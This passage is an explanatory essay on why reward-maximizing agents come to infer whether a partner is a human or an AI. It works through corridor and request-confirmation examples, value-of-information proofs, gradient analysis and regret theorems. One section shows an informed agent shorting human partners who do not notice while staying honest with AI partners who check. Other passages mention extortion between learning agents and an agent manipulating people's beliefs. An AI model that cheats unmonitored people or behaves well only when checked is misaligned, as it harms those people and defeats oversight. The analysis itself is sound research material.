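# Why reward maximization pushes agents to infer hidden partner types

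## Partner types, rewards and what it means to ignore identity

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what happens and adjusting it to earn more. The agent may sometimes work with a person and sometimes with another AI system. A designer can't ensure that it treats both kinds of partner alike just by using the same reward for both. If people and AI systems behave differently, and the agent does better by responding to them differently, it earns more by working out which one it faces, even though it isn't directly rewarded for identifying its partner.

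Suppose a delivery robot spends each shift in a narrow warehouse corridor with one partner. On half of its shifts the partner is a person, and on the other half it is a robot from another manufacturer. Whenever the two meet, they must step aside at the same moment, each to its own left or right. They pass if both go left or both go right, and otherwise they block each other. The delivery robot earns 1 for passing and 0 for blocking, with either partner. Its sensors detect the partner's position but not whether the partner is a person or a robot. People go right 80% of the time, and the other robots go left 90% of the time.

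Each meeting is a game in the technical sense, with players, actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every combination of actions. The expected reward of an action is its average payoff over all chance outcomes. A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected reward against a given partner's behavior. The best response is to keep right against a person, which earns 0.8, and to keep left against the other robot, which earns 0.9. A delivery robot that always keeps left averages 0.55 over the two kinds of partner, and one that always keeps right averages 0.45.

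A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, and it may use the whole history of what the agent has observed, done and earned. In the corridor, even a very crude use of history lets the robot adapt to its partner. Suppose the robot keeps left at the first meeting and, at the second, copies the side its partner took at the first. Its expected reward at the second meeting is then 0.75. The robot now mostly keeps right with people and left with robots, even though the reward rule is unchanged and the input still contains no label.

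The copying robot has no concept of a person. It sorts partners by habit, so it treats a person who happens to keep left the way it treats machines. In the weakest sense, an agent infers its partner's type if its actions depend on a type signal, which is anything it observes that is more likely with one type of partner than with the other. Showing that an agent also forms a general category of "human" and carries it from one task to the next requires separate evidence.

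### Harsanyi's lottery

The standard mathematics for hidden types comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was working on a different problem. Game theory in the 1960s dealt almost entirely with games whose rules every player knows. But two firms that compete on price, for example, do not know each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

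Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, replaced this regress with a lottery that draws a type for each player before play begins. In the pricing example, a firm's type covers its costs, its finances and how much it knows about its rival. Each player learns only its own type, but all players know the probability of every combination of types. Beliefs about beliefs need no separate treatment, because a player's type includes its information and everyone's beliefs derive from the same distribution. Economists now call that distribution the common prior, and a game of this form a Bayesian game.

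After the draw, players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weights each type by how likely it made the evidence. In the corridor, the prior probability of a person is 0.5. If the partner keeps right at the first meeting, the probability rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89. If the partner keeps left, it falls to about 0.18. Keeping right is better only when the probability of a person exceeds 4/7, so a single observation determines the robot's next action. A much weaker signal would change the robot's beliefs but not its action if the probability stayed below 4/7 whatever the robot saw.

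The solution concept for Bayesian games is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A strategy in a Bayesian game specifies what a player would do for each type it might have. Strategies are in equilibrium when no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy, where the expectation is over the other players' types. Part II of Harsanyi's work (1968) showed that the ordinary equilibria of the lottery game are exactly the equilibria of the original game with unknown payoffs. A player's strategy depends on its own type but never directly on its partner's, so the player can respond to the partner's type only through evidence about it.

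The common prior was the contested part. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) call it a strong assumption, since under it players can disagree only if their information differs. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, cite critics who find it neither plausible nor meaningful as an account of players' beliefs. Harsanyi himself, in Part III (1968), extended the theory to games without a common prior, though he advised analysts to assume one unless they had special reasons not to.

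The objection is much weaker for an agent in training, because its partners really are drawn at random. Harsanyi had described players drawn at random from mixed populations as an aid to intuition. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes roughly this procedure. Its training program holds 16 artificial partners of differing style and skill and picks one uniformly at random for each episode. The agent does not need to know these odds, since training adjusts it to whatever mixture it meets. Problems arise if the mixture in use later differs from the one in training. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) found in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that an agent's prior beliefs about types can significantly affect its payoffs even in the long run.

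### Types that want different things and types that do different things

Harsanyi's firms behave differently because their payoffs differ. Later work added types defined only by their behavior. In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) gives the example of a firm that always puts in high effort, for whatever reason. Its customers choose between an expensive and a cheap product. A customer gets 3 from the expensive product and 2 from the cheap one if effort is high, but 0 and 1 if effort is low. The customer's best response therefore depends on the firm's effort, not its motives.

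Whether partner types differ in the strategies they can play or in their payoffs can affect what happens in equilibrium. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. With a known number of rounds and no uncertainty, two rational players defect throughout. Suppose instead that one player suspects, with some small probability, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. In every equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues considered, the number of rounds in which either player defects then stays below a fixed bound, however long the game. If each player instead suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, which is a difference in payoffs,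 cooperation becomes possible but equilibria without it remain.

Still, the line between behavioral types and uncertainty about payoffs is partly a modeler's choice. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, proved that any finitely repeated game with behavioral types has a strategically equivalent version in which players are uncertain only about the payoffs of each round. Their construction assumes that the possible payoffs are varied enough and that players do not know their own payoffs.

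One can describe humans and AI systems by how they value outcomes or by how they act. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) takes the first approach. Its AI players learn to maximize the payoffs as given, while its human players first convert payoffs into gains and losses from a reference point. Albrecht and colleagues take the second, treating a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of play and returns a probability for each action. The second description suits this question better because the agent's reward depends on what its partner does, not on why. It also allows a type to stay fixed while behavior changes, so a person who learns during the game is still running one program throughout.

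### Four meanings of "identity-blind"

Calling a system identity-blind can mean any of four things. The first is that the reward depends on what happens and not on which type of partner took part. The second is that the inputs contain no field that names the type. The third is that the agent's memory, the internal state from which it picks its action, carries no information about the type beyond what the task situation already gives. The fourth is that the agent's policy is the same toward both types whenever the task situation is the same, so that P(a | x, human) = P(a | x, AI), where x is the task situation and a is the action.

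Whether an agent counts as blind depends on what the task situation includes. A partner's past moves belong among the signals rather than in the task situation, because the partner's last swerve has no effect on whether the next passing succeeds and matters only as evidence of what the partner will do. If the task situation included past moves, the copying robot would count as blind, because it treats equal histories equally.

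Even together, a blind reward and blind inputs do not guarantee that an agent's memory or policy will be blind to its partner's identity. The corridor robot is one counterexample, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides another from actual training. Its agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed program with randomly chosen habits. The payoff table was the same in every game, and the agents received no identifiers. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the fixed programs shifted, within a single episode, to the best response to whichever program it faced. All of these partners were artificial, so the result bears only indirectly on telling humans from AI systems, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove the guarantee.

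Of the last two properties, a blind memory implies a blind policy, because the policy cannot depend on the type if the internal state holds no information about it. The converse is false, since an agent may encode its partner's type without acting on it. Finding the type encoded in a network's activity therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it.

Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks in partly hidden environments. The networks carried an internal state from one step to the next, and as training went on, this state held more information about the hidden variables that mattered for choosing well and less about those that did not. These variables described an environment rather than a partner, but if the finding carries over, an agent would come to track its partner's type where the type affects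 its reward and keep less information about it where it does not.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting reward-maximizing agents to infer their partners' types rests on four claims.

1. Humans and AI systems behave differently in the task. Experiments that put both into the same game for the same stakes bear on this directly.
2. The difference changes the agent's best response. This is a matter of calculation, from the payoffs together with the behavior that such experiments measure.
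3. Signals of the partner's type reach the agent before it has to act. The relevant evidence is how well people, statistical classifiers or AI models can tell the two types apart from what the agent would see.
4. Training finds the gain. Training experiments test this. Evolutionary models bear on it by analogy, with natural selection in the place of the training algorithm.

The second premise fails more easily than one might expect. In one game from the Brown University notes, a player has a partner who can be one of two types with different payoffs. The player earns more by defecting than by cooperating whatever the partner does, so knowing the partner's type would not help it, and a policy that ignores identity loses no reward.

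In repeated play, the third premise almost follows from the first, since any difference in behavior that the agent can observe is itself a type signal. The third premise needs separate justification when the two sides meet once and move simultaneously, because the agent must then find its evidence in something that precedes the move, such as a message or the setting.

The first three premises show at most that some policy sensitive to type would earn more than every type-blind one, but not how much more. That amount is the value of information, the gain in best achievable expected reward from being able to act on a signal, and it may be too small for training to pick up. Theorems about agents that perform nearly as well as possible establish what such an agent must remember, but not whether a given training method produces one. The fourth premise is therefore an empirical claim about algorithms,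 and it could be true of some but not others.

Inferring a partner's type can help or hurt the partner, depending on the game. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) built an agent that starts from a list of possible types, updates their probabilities from its partner's moves and plans a best response to the updated probabilities. Visitors to a public science exhibition played two repeated games against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent got its human partners to cooperate, which was better for both sides, and the researchers describe this as manipulating people's beliefs. In rock-paper-scissors, where one side's win is the other's loss, the same method won significantly more often than the people did.

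An agent that adapts to its partner can also be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to best-respond within an episode and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by steering how it adapted, so that the first kept cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. An identity-blind reward does not distinguish between extortion and mutual cooperation, because it rises whenever the agent's own payoff rises and includes the partner's welfare only if the designer adds it.

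## What a partner's type is worth to a reward maximizer

The corridor robot earns 0.55 per meeting on average if it always keeps left, and 0.75 after it has watched its partner pass. If it knew for certain whether the partner was a person or a robot, it could expect 0.85. One observation is therefore worth 0.20 to it, and certainty is worth 0.30.

To put this generally, let t be the partner's type, s the signal, a the action, and r(a, t) the expected reward of that action against that type. The value of the signal is

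V = Σ_s P(s) max_a Σ_t P(t | s) r(a, t) − max_a Σ_t P(t) r(a, t).

In the first term, the agent sees the signal, revises its beliefs and picks the best action for them, and the sum averages the results over all signals. In the second term, it has to pick one action for all partners. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes the value of information to a lone decision-maker in the same way. A decision-maker is "lone" if nobody else adjusts to what it knows, so an agent with a partner still counts if the partner's habits are fixed. The calculations below assume fixed habits. Where partners do adjust, more information can leave a player worse off.

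If the signal fully reveals the type, V is also the regret of the best blind policy relative to an agent that always knows its partner's type.

### Why free information cannot lower the best expected reward

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that V is never negative. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why probabilities based on more evidence should guide action better than those based on less, and Good answered that acting on the probabilities with more evidence behind them earns at least as much in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces closely related arguments to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished pages from the 1920s.

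The proof is short. Write g(a, s) = Σ_t P(t) P(s | t) r(a, t). This is the part of action a's expected reward that comes from the occasions on which the signal is s. By Bayes' rule, the value of the signal becomes

V = Σ_s max_a g(a, s) − max_a Σ_s g(a, s).

Let a* be the best single action for an agent that cannot see the signal. For every signal s, max_a g(a, s) is at least g(a*, s), because a* is one of the actions the maximum is taken over. V is the sum of these differences over all signals, so V ≥ 0. It is positive if any signal that can occur makes another action strictly better than a*, and zero otherwise.

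Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares signals to US states and actions to tax regimes. A government that wants to maximize the country's total net income could impose one regime everywhere or give each state the regime that works best there. Choosing state by state can't lower the total, since no state would do worse than under the uniform regime. It raises the total unless the uniform regime was already among the best for every state.

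Skyrms spells out that Good's proof assumes the agent loses nothing by getting the information, and that getting it doesn't change what the agent is trying to find out. He illustrates a failure of the second assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked one last time whether it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Watching a partner step aside doesn't change the partner, but asking it whether it is human might change how it behaves afterward. Wheeler holds that apparent exceptions to Good's principle always involve a hidden loss from learning. The philosopher Schwarz describes a stranger case, in which a psychologist has filled two boxes based on a prediction of whether the chooser will look out of a window, and it is rational not to look.

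Good's agent must also know that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose well. Even that may not be enough if its evidence is inexact. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who glances at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and who can place the hand only to within one step on either side. The person can bet on whether the hand points to an odd or an even number. If it points to 52, the person can tell only that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so the evidence favors betting on odd, which loses. The evidence favors the losing bet in the same way at all 60 positions. Ahmed and Salow conclude that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

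Reinforcement learning comes close to following that advice. It compares rules for choosing actions from observations by how much reward they earn, so the agent need not interpret its evidence correctly or even hold beliefs. Because some of these rules ignore the signal, the best rule with access to the signal must earn at least as much as the best rule without it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give the same reason why more information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

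### Acting at once or confirming first

Suppose an agent carries out requests, half of them from AI systems and half from people. The AI systems specify exactly what they want, so acting at once earns 10 on average. People leave things out, so when the agent acts at once it often does the wrong job and earns only 2 on average. It can instead confirm the details first, which takes time but earns 7 with either kind of partner. The reward is identity-blind, since it depends only on how well and how quickly the agent does the job.

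An agent that cannot tell its partners apart earns an average of 6 per request by always acting at once and 7 by always confirming, so it confirms. If it knew each partner's type, it would act at once with AI systems, confirm with people, and earn an average of 8.5, so knowing the type is worth 1.5 per request.

The agent might instead get an imperfect signal, perhaps the wording of the request, that points to the correct type with probability q whichever type the partner is. If the signal points to an AI, the partner is an AI with probability q, and acting at once earns 10q + 2(1 − q), or 8q + 2. That beats the 7 from confirming only if q is above 0.625. If a signal that accurate points to a human, confirming is still better. Each signal occurs half the time, so the agent earns an average of ½(8q + 2) + ½(7), or 4q + 4.5. The signal is therefore worth 4q − 2.5, the gain over always confirming.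 Below q = 0.625 it is worth nothing. A signal with an accuracy of 0.6, for example, is evidence about the partner's type, but confirming is the better choice whichever type it points to.

Economists have studied this flat stretch since 1984, when Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a result that *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* describes as influential. They found that, in a seemingly general model, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. If the information is useful at all, its returns must then increase over some range, as they do here once accuracy passes 0.625. The shape depends partly on how one measures the amount of information, and Whitmeyer (2024) shows in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the returns never increase under one natural measure.

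The payoffs also determine which kind of evidence is worth more. Suppose half of the AI systems attach a tag to their requests that no person attaches, and half of the people misspell a word, which the AI systems never do. Checking for the tag is worth 0.75 to the agent, and checking for the misspelling is worth 0.25. If confirming earned 5 instead of 7, the two values would swap, because the agent would then act at once by default and gain more from evidence that identifies people.

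Some signals are better than others for every purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, it can achieve every combination of expected losses that the other can, an idea that came from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that an experiment is more informative in this sense if adding noise to it can reproduce the other. For example, randomly flipping one in eight readings of a 90% accurate signal produces an 80% accurate signal, so the 90% signal is worth at least as much in every task and with every mix of partners. When there are only two hypotheses, such as human and AI, Blackwell also proved the converse. Neither the tag nor the misspelling can be reproduced by adding noise to the other, so each is the better signal for some task.

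Readings that are worth nothing alone can be worth something together. Suppose the agent gets two readings with an accuracy of 0.6 before it must decide, and that they are independent once the partner's type is given. Both point to an AI with probability 0.36 if the partner is an AI and 0.16 if it is a human, or 0.26 overall. When they do, the probability that the partner is an AI is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and acting at once earns about 7.54 instead of 7. If the readings disagree or both point to a human, the agent confirms as before. The two readings together are therefore worth 0.26 × 0.54, or 0.14. Four readings are worth 0.26, ten 0.53 and fifty 1.21, out of a possible 1.5.

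A longer interaction can therefore undermine a blind policy even when no single moment reveals much about the partner. But repeated observations help only if they add new information. If the agent recognizes a partner only by its formal tone, a hundred formal sentences may tell it little more than ten. The partner's choices in a varied task are likely to provide more new information.

### How training finds a weak signal

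Good and Blackwell studied the best use of a signal, but not whether training would find that use. The confirmation example is simple enough to work this out exactly for policy-gradient methods, a common family that adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

Let s be +1 if the signal points to an AI and −1 if it points to a human. The agent acts at once with probability σ(b + ws), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bias b sets how often the agent acts at once overall, and the weight w sets how much the signal changes that probability. When w is zero, the policy is blind to the signal.

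Compared with confirming, acting at once changes the expected reward by 8q − 5 after a signal that points to an AI, and by 3 − 8q after one that points to a human. The policy as a whole therefore earns

J = 7 + ½(8q − 5)σ(b + w) + ½(3 − 8q)σ(b − w).

The slope of σ at b is p(1 − p), where p = σ(b) is the probability that a blind agent acts at once. Differentiating J with respect to w and then setting w to zero gives

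∂J/∂w = 8p(1 − p)(q − ½).

This is positive for any accuracy q above 0.5, as long as the agent still mixes its actions, even between 0.5 and 0.625, where the best policy ignores the signal. In that range, an agent that acts at once on half of its requests would do better never to act at once, but until it stops, it gains by doing so more with partners who are likelier to be AI systems and less with others. An untrained policy usually mixes its actions, so training starts by pushing it to use the signal.

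If q is above 0.625, the agent then becomes ever more likely to act at once after a signal that points to an AI and ever less likely to do so after one that points to a human, so it approaches the informed policy. If q is below 0.625, it learns to confirm after both signals and approaches the blind policy, but it learns this faster for the signal that points to a human. At q = 0.6, an agent that follows the exact gradient for long enough almost always confirms, but the rare cases where it acts at once are nine times as common after a signal that points to an AI. The weight w settles at about 1.1 instead of returning to zero, so the agent would look blind in nearly any test of its behavior even though its parameters still give the signal weight.

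The factor p(1 − p) can also keep a blind policy in place when a better one exists, because the agent explores too little. Suppose the agent learned to confirm before any useful signal was available, and now acts at once on only one request in a thousand. If a highly accurate signal then appears, the gradient on w is about 250 times weaker than it would be for an agent that acts at once half the time. A fully deterministic agent that always confirms never discovers that acting at once earns 10 with AI systems.

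Designers often counter this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. If the bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how random its choices are, the best logistic policy has w = (8q − 4)/τ, which is above zero for every q above 0.5. The best policy then no longer ignores a weak signal, because an agent that must sometimes act at once does better to do so when its partner is probably an AI.

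These results assume that the agent receives the signal directly. A neural network that sees only raw text or movements must first learn to extract the signal, and it estimates the gradient from a limited sample of noisy rewards. In a short training run, that noise could easily hide a gain of 0.14 per request.

### Partners who punish and partners who do not notice

In the confirmation example, telling partners apart benefits everyone, because people get the careful treatment they need and AI systems get quick service. The same reward calculation can also favor exploiting a partner.

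Suppose the agent supplies goods and can deliver either the full amount (cooperate) or less (defect). Cooperating earns 3 with any partner. AI partners check every delivery and punish shortfalls, so defecting against them earns 1. Human partners do not notice shortfalls, so defecting against them earns 5. Sixty percent of the partners are AI systems.

A blind agent earns 3 per delivery by cooperating with everyone and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 by defecting against everyone, so it cooperates with everyone, including humans. An agent that knows each partner's type cooperates with the AI systems and cheats the humans, which earns it 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Knowing the type therefore adds 0.8 per delivery, all of it from cheating humans.

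The blind agent delivers honestly to humans only because any partner might be an AI system that checks. If a is the share of AI systems, defecting against everyone earns 5 − 4a, which is more than the 3 earned by honest delivery whenever a is below one half. The best blind policy is then to cheat everyone. At a share of 40%, for instance, the blind agent earns 3.4 by doing so, while an informed agent earns 4.2 by cheating only the humans. Information is again worth 0.8, but the gain now comes from avoiding the AI systems' punishments, and the humans are cheated whether or not the agent is informed.

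While at least half of the partners are AI systems, a noisy signal with accuracy q is worth 2(q − a) if q is greater than a, the share of partners that are AI systems, and nothing otherwise. If that share is 60%, the agent starts to cheat partners who appear human once its signal is more than 60% accurate. If the share were 90%, the agent would not cheat them even with an 85% accurate signal, since a partner who looked human would still probably be an AI.

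### When a blind policy loses nothing

A single formula covers both examples. Start from the blind policy's action, the best one for partners on average. Suppose a different action would earn G more against one type, which makes up a share m of partners, and L less against the other. Let the signal point to the first type with probability h when the partner really is of that type, and with probability f when it is not. If reading the signal costs c, then using it changes the agent's expected reward by

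mGh − (1 − m)Lf − c.

In the confirmation example, m is 0.5, G is 3 and L is 5. In the example with punishment, the first type is human, m is 0.4, and G and L are both 2. The signal matters only through h and f, which correspond to the two possible errors, missing a partner of the first type and mistaking another partner for one. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, found more generally that, with two hypotheses, these two kinds of error are enough to describe the whole comparison between experiments. A blind policy is safe from a given signal when the change is zero or negative, which can happen in four ways.

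**The types share a best response.** Then no action has a positive G, even if the types behave very differently. If people in the confirmation example wrote better requests, so that acting at once earned 8 with them instead of 2, acting at once would be the best action with everyone. AI systems would still be the better partners, at 10, but the agent would gain nothing by identifying them. This is the most robust of the four conditions because it holds for any mix of partners, any signal, however accurate, and any length of interaction.

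The best response can also be the same for different partner types once the agent knows enough about the task. Schurz observes in *The requirement of total evidence* that Good's theorem seems to conflict with rules against discrimination, because such rules require decision-makers to disregard evidence such as an applicant's sex. Schurz explains that the conflict disappears when other evidence "screens off" the trait, making it irrelevant to the decision. If every request came with a completeness score that fully determined how well acting at once would work, the agent could use the score alone and lose no reward, even though AI systems would usually score higher. Its policy would still count as blind in the sense used earlier, because the score is part of the task situation and not just a clue to who sent the request.

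**No signal is strong enough.** Even if obtaining it loses the agent no reward, a signal is useful only if h/f exceeds (1 − m)L/(mG), which is 5/3 in the confirmation example. A single reading with an accuracy of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5, which is too low. But the ratios of independent readings multiply, so two that agree give 2.25, and enough agreeing readings can pass any finite threshold. The condition is therefore most likely to hold in a brief encounter, or where the available clues all repeat one another.

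**The mix is lopsided.** If 99% of the partners in the example with punishment are AI systems, the agent needs a likelihood ratio above 99 before it cheats an apparent human. If each reading is 60% accurate, readings that point to a human must outnumber the others by 12. With a real human, that lead grows by one every five readings on average, so reaching it takes about 60 readings. A lopsided mix therefore delays the use of weak signals but doesn't rule it out. It also limits the possible gain. Here, even an agent that always knows the type gains only 0.02 per delivery, a difference that training might never pick up.

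**Inferring a partner's type can use up more reward than it gains.** In the confirmation example, an agent should give up at most 1.5 units of reward to learn its partner's type with certainty for a single request, but at most 0.14 for a package of two readings with an accuracy of 0.6. If it can take the readings one at a time, it needs the second only when the first points to an AI, which happens half the time. It then takes 1.5 readings on average and should give up at most about 0.09 for each. An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly can reuse what it learns, so even if it gave up 10 units for certainty about the partner's type, it would recover them within seven requests.

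Here, c includes only what lowers the reward. Delay counts if slower work earns less. Computing time doesn't count unless the designer penalizes the agent for it, although a network with limited memory may still have to give up something else to keep track of its partner. A designer could also raise c directly by adding a penalty for information during training.

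## Theorems showing that low regret requires a memory of hidden type

Showing that a type signal is worth using does not show that an agent must keep a record of its partner's type, because another policy might do as well without one. Several theorems settle the question by assuming that an agent performs nearly as well as possible and deriving what its memory must contain.

### From good regulators to world models

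The oldest result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators that respond to events in a system to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds the same way to the same state of the system. They called such a regulator a model of the system and concluded that good control requires making a model.

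Even a regulator that gives the same response to every state counts as a model in this sense, as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If acting at once were the best way to handle every request, an agent that always acted at once would count as a model of its partners. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accepts this consequence. Its theorem allows one to attribute a model even to a doorstop, but a trivial one that never changes, whereas a detective's model changes with every clue. The 1970 proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, as John Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, so it does not cover hidden types.

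Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals, by inferring an agent's expectations from its choices. Suppose the delivery robot from the corridor knows that its partner is a person, and its designer offers it a bet on the next ten meetings. Its first action commits it either to "the partner goes right at most k times" or to "the partner goes right more than k times". Because people go right 80% of the time, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is 7 or less, and on "at most k" when k is 8 or more. If its partner were another robot, it would switch bets between k = 0 and k = 1. Anyone who can vary k can therefore learn the partner's habits from the agent's choices alone.

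In general, let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices then determine every P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the margin of error for an 80% habit is 0.06. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action provably needs no such model.

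This theorem concerns how an environment works, not which of several hidden cases the agent is in. It assumes the agent sees the whole state at every step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops that assumption, but the goals still refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Both theorems assume the agent can reach any state from any other. A fixed partner type breaks this assumption if it counts as part of the state, because no action turns a person into an AI system.

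### When two types need different actions

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act in one of several hidden domains. The domain determines how the environment responds to the agent's actions and stays fixed throughout each episode. The reward rule is the same in every domain. The paper does not discuss partners, but a partner with fixed habits is also a hidden condition that determines how the environment responds, so one can read "domain" as "partner type". This reading is an inference, and it holds only to the extent that real partners fit the theorem's assumptions.

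The theorem concerns a situation that looks the same in two domains but requires different actions. Yamin and colleagues call it a bottleneck because any policy close enough to optimal reaches it with probability at least ρ. No action can be good in both domains, since the agent could then use that action in both and would not need to remember which domain it was in. In each domain, every good action must also be worth at least g more than any action that is not good, assuming optimal play afterward.

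Let ε be the most by which the agent's expected reward falls short, in any domain, of what an agent that knew the domain could earn. Let γ be the discount factor, which shrinks rewards by a fixed proportion for each step of delay, and let t be the step at which the agent reaches the bottleneck. Besides its current goal, the agent has only its memory to choose from. Yamin and colleagues prove that its memory at the bottleneck must then follow different distributions in the two domains, at a distance of at least

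1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γ^t g)

for each domain, with that domain's own t.

The distance is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the two types are equally common, someone who read the agent's memory could correctly identify its partner's type with probability (1 + distance)/2.

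In the confirmation example, acting at once beats confirming by 3 with AI systems, and confirming beats acting at once by 5 with people, so g is 3. Suppose the agent gets some evidence about who sent the request and then chooses immediately, so discounting is negligible and ρ is 1. If it comes within 0.3 of the optimum with each type, both values of η are 0.1. The distance between its memories of people and of AI systems is therefore at least 0.8, and someone reading its memory could identify the partner's type at least 90% of the time.

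The agent loses 3 each time it confirms a request from an AI system, so it must act at once on at least 90% of these requests to keep its average loss to 0.3. It loses at least 3 each time it acts at once on a person's request, so it can do so on at most 10% of those. Because the agent chooses its actions based on its memory, these frequencies can differ by 80 percentage points only if its distributions of memories for the two partner types differ by at least that much.

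Using the full gap of 5 for people tightens the result. The agent can act at once on at most 6% of their requests, and the distance is at least 0.84. This bound reaches zero when the allowed shortfall is 1.875, which is also the smallest shortfall a blind policy can guarantee with both types. A blind agent that acts at once on three-eighths of all requests falls 1.875 short with each type, and every other blind policy does worse with one of them. The bound is weaker if the choice is rare. If it came up in only one interaction in five, a shortfall of 0.3 per interaction would make both η values 0.5 with the common gap of 3, and the theorem would no longer imply any difference in memory.

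Mathematicians have long known that an agent in a partly hidden environment can act optimally if it tracks the probabilities of the hidden states. Yamin and colleagues show that low regret requires some memory of the hidden state, whatever form that memory takes and whether or not the agent reasons in probabilities.

### The ForkWorld test

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and which of the two ends it should reach. In one domain the controls work normally, and in the other the up and down actions are swapped. The agent receives 1 for reaching the correct end and 0 for reaching the wrong end or running out of time, and it loses 0.01 per step. An agent that commits to an arm without knowing the domain reaches the correct end half the time.

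Six kinds of agent were trained for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds. Some were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. A simple classifier was then trained to guess the domain from an agent's internal state at the fork.

| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on return visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sees a window of three steps, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 |
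| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but knows the domain | 1.00 | – |
| Recurrent, and knows the domain | 0.78 | – |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right 48% of the time for all four agents that did not know the domain. This is chance level because nothing in the corridor depends on the domain. One step into an arm reveals how the controls work. When agents with memory returned to the fork after such a step, the classifier could identify the domain from their internal states almost perfectly.

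The agent without memory did worse than a coin flip because it often failed to choose a branch at the fork before time ran out, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to conflicting training signals. The recurrent agents still failed in about a quarter of all episodes, even though their memories separated the domains nearly perfectly on return visits, so encoding a hidden type is not enough for success. Their failures probably had little to do with inferring the domain, since the recurrent agent that knew the domain from the start did no better.

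ForkWorld illustrates the mechanism better than it tests the bound. A wrong turn reduces the total reward by only about 0.04, through the steps needed to go back. Every agent must risk this loss on its first visit, so none can get close enough to the informed optimum for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore does not predict the separation on later visits, but the separation arises for the reason the theorem describes: the agent needs different actions in the two domains, and it now has the evidence to choose between them.

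### Average regret is enough

Yamin and colleagues require the agent to do well with every type, but training usually rewards average performance across types. If 99% of requests come from AI systems, an agent that always acts immediately earns 5 less reward than the optimum with people, but only 0.05 less on average.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a limit on average regret. It measures regret against the best the agent could do with its own history, not against an agent that knows the hidden state, so the agent does not have to identify its situation with near certainty.

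The method is to turn prediction into betting. The agent sees a history and bets on whether some event will follow. The corridor game already has this form, because keeping right is a bet that the partner will keep right. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, where m is the margin, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. As a fraction of the best possible success rate, its regret is

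w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

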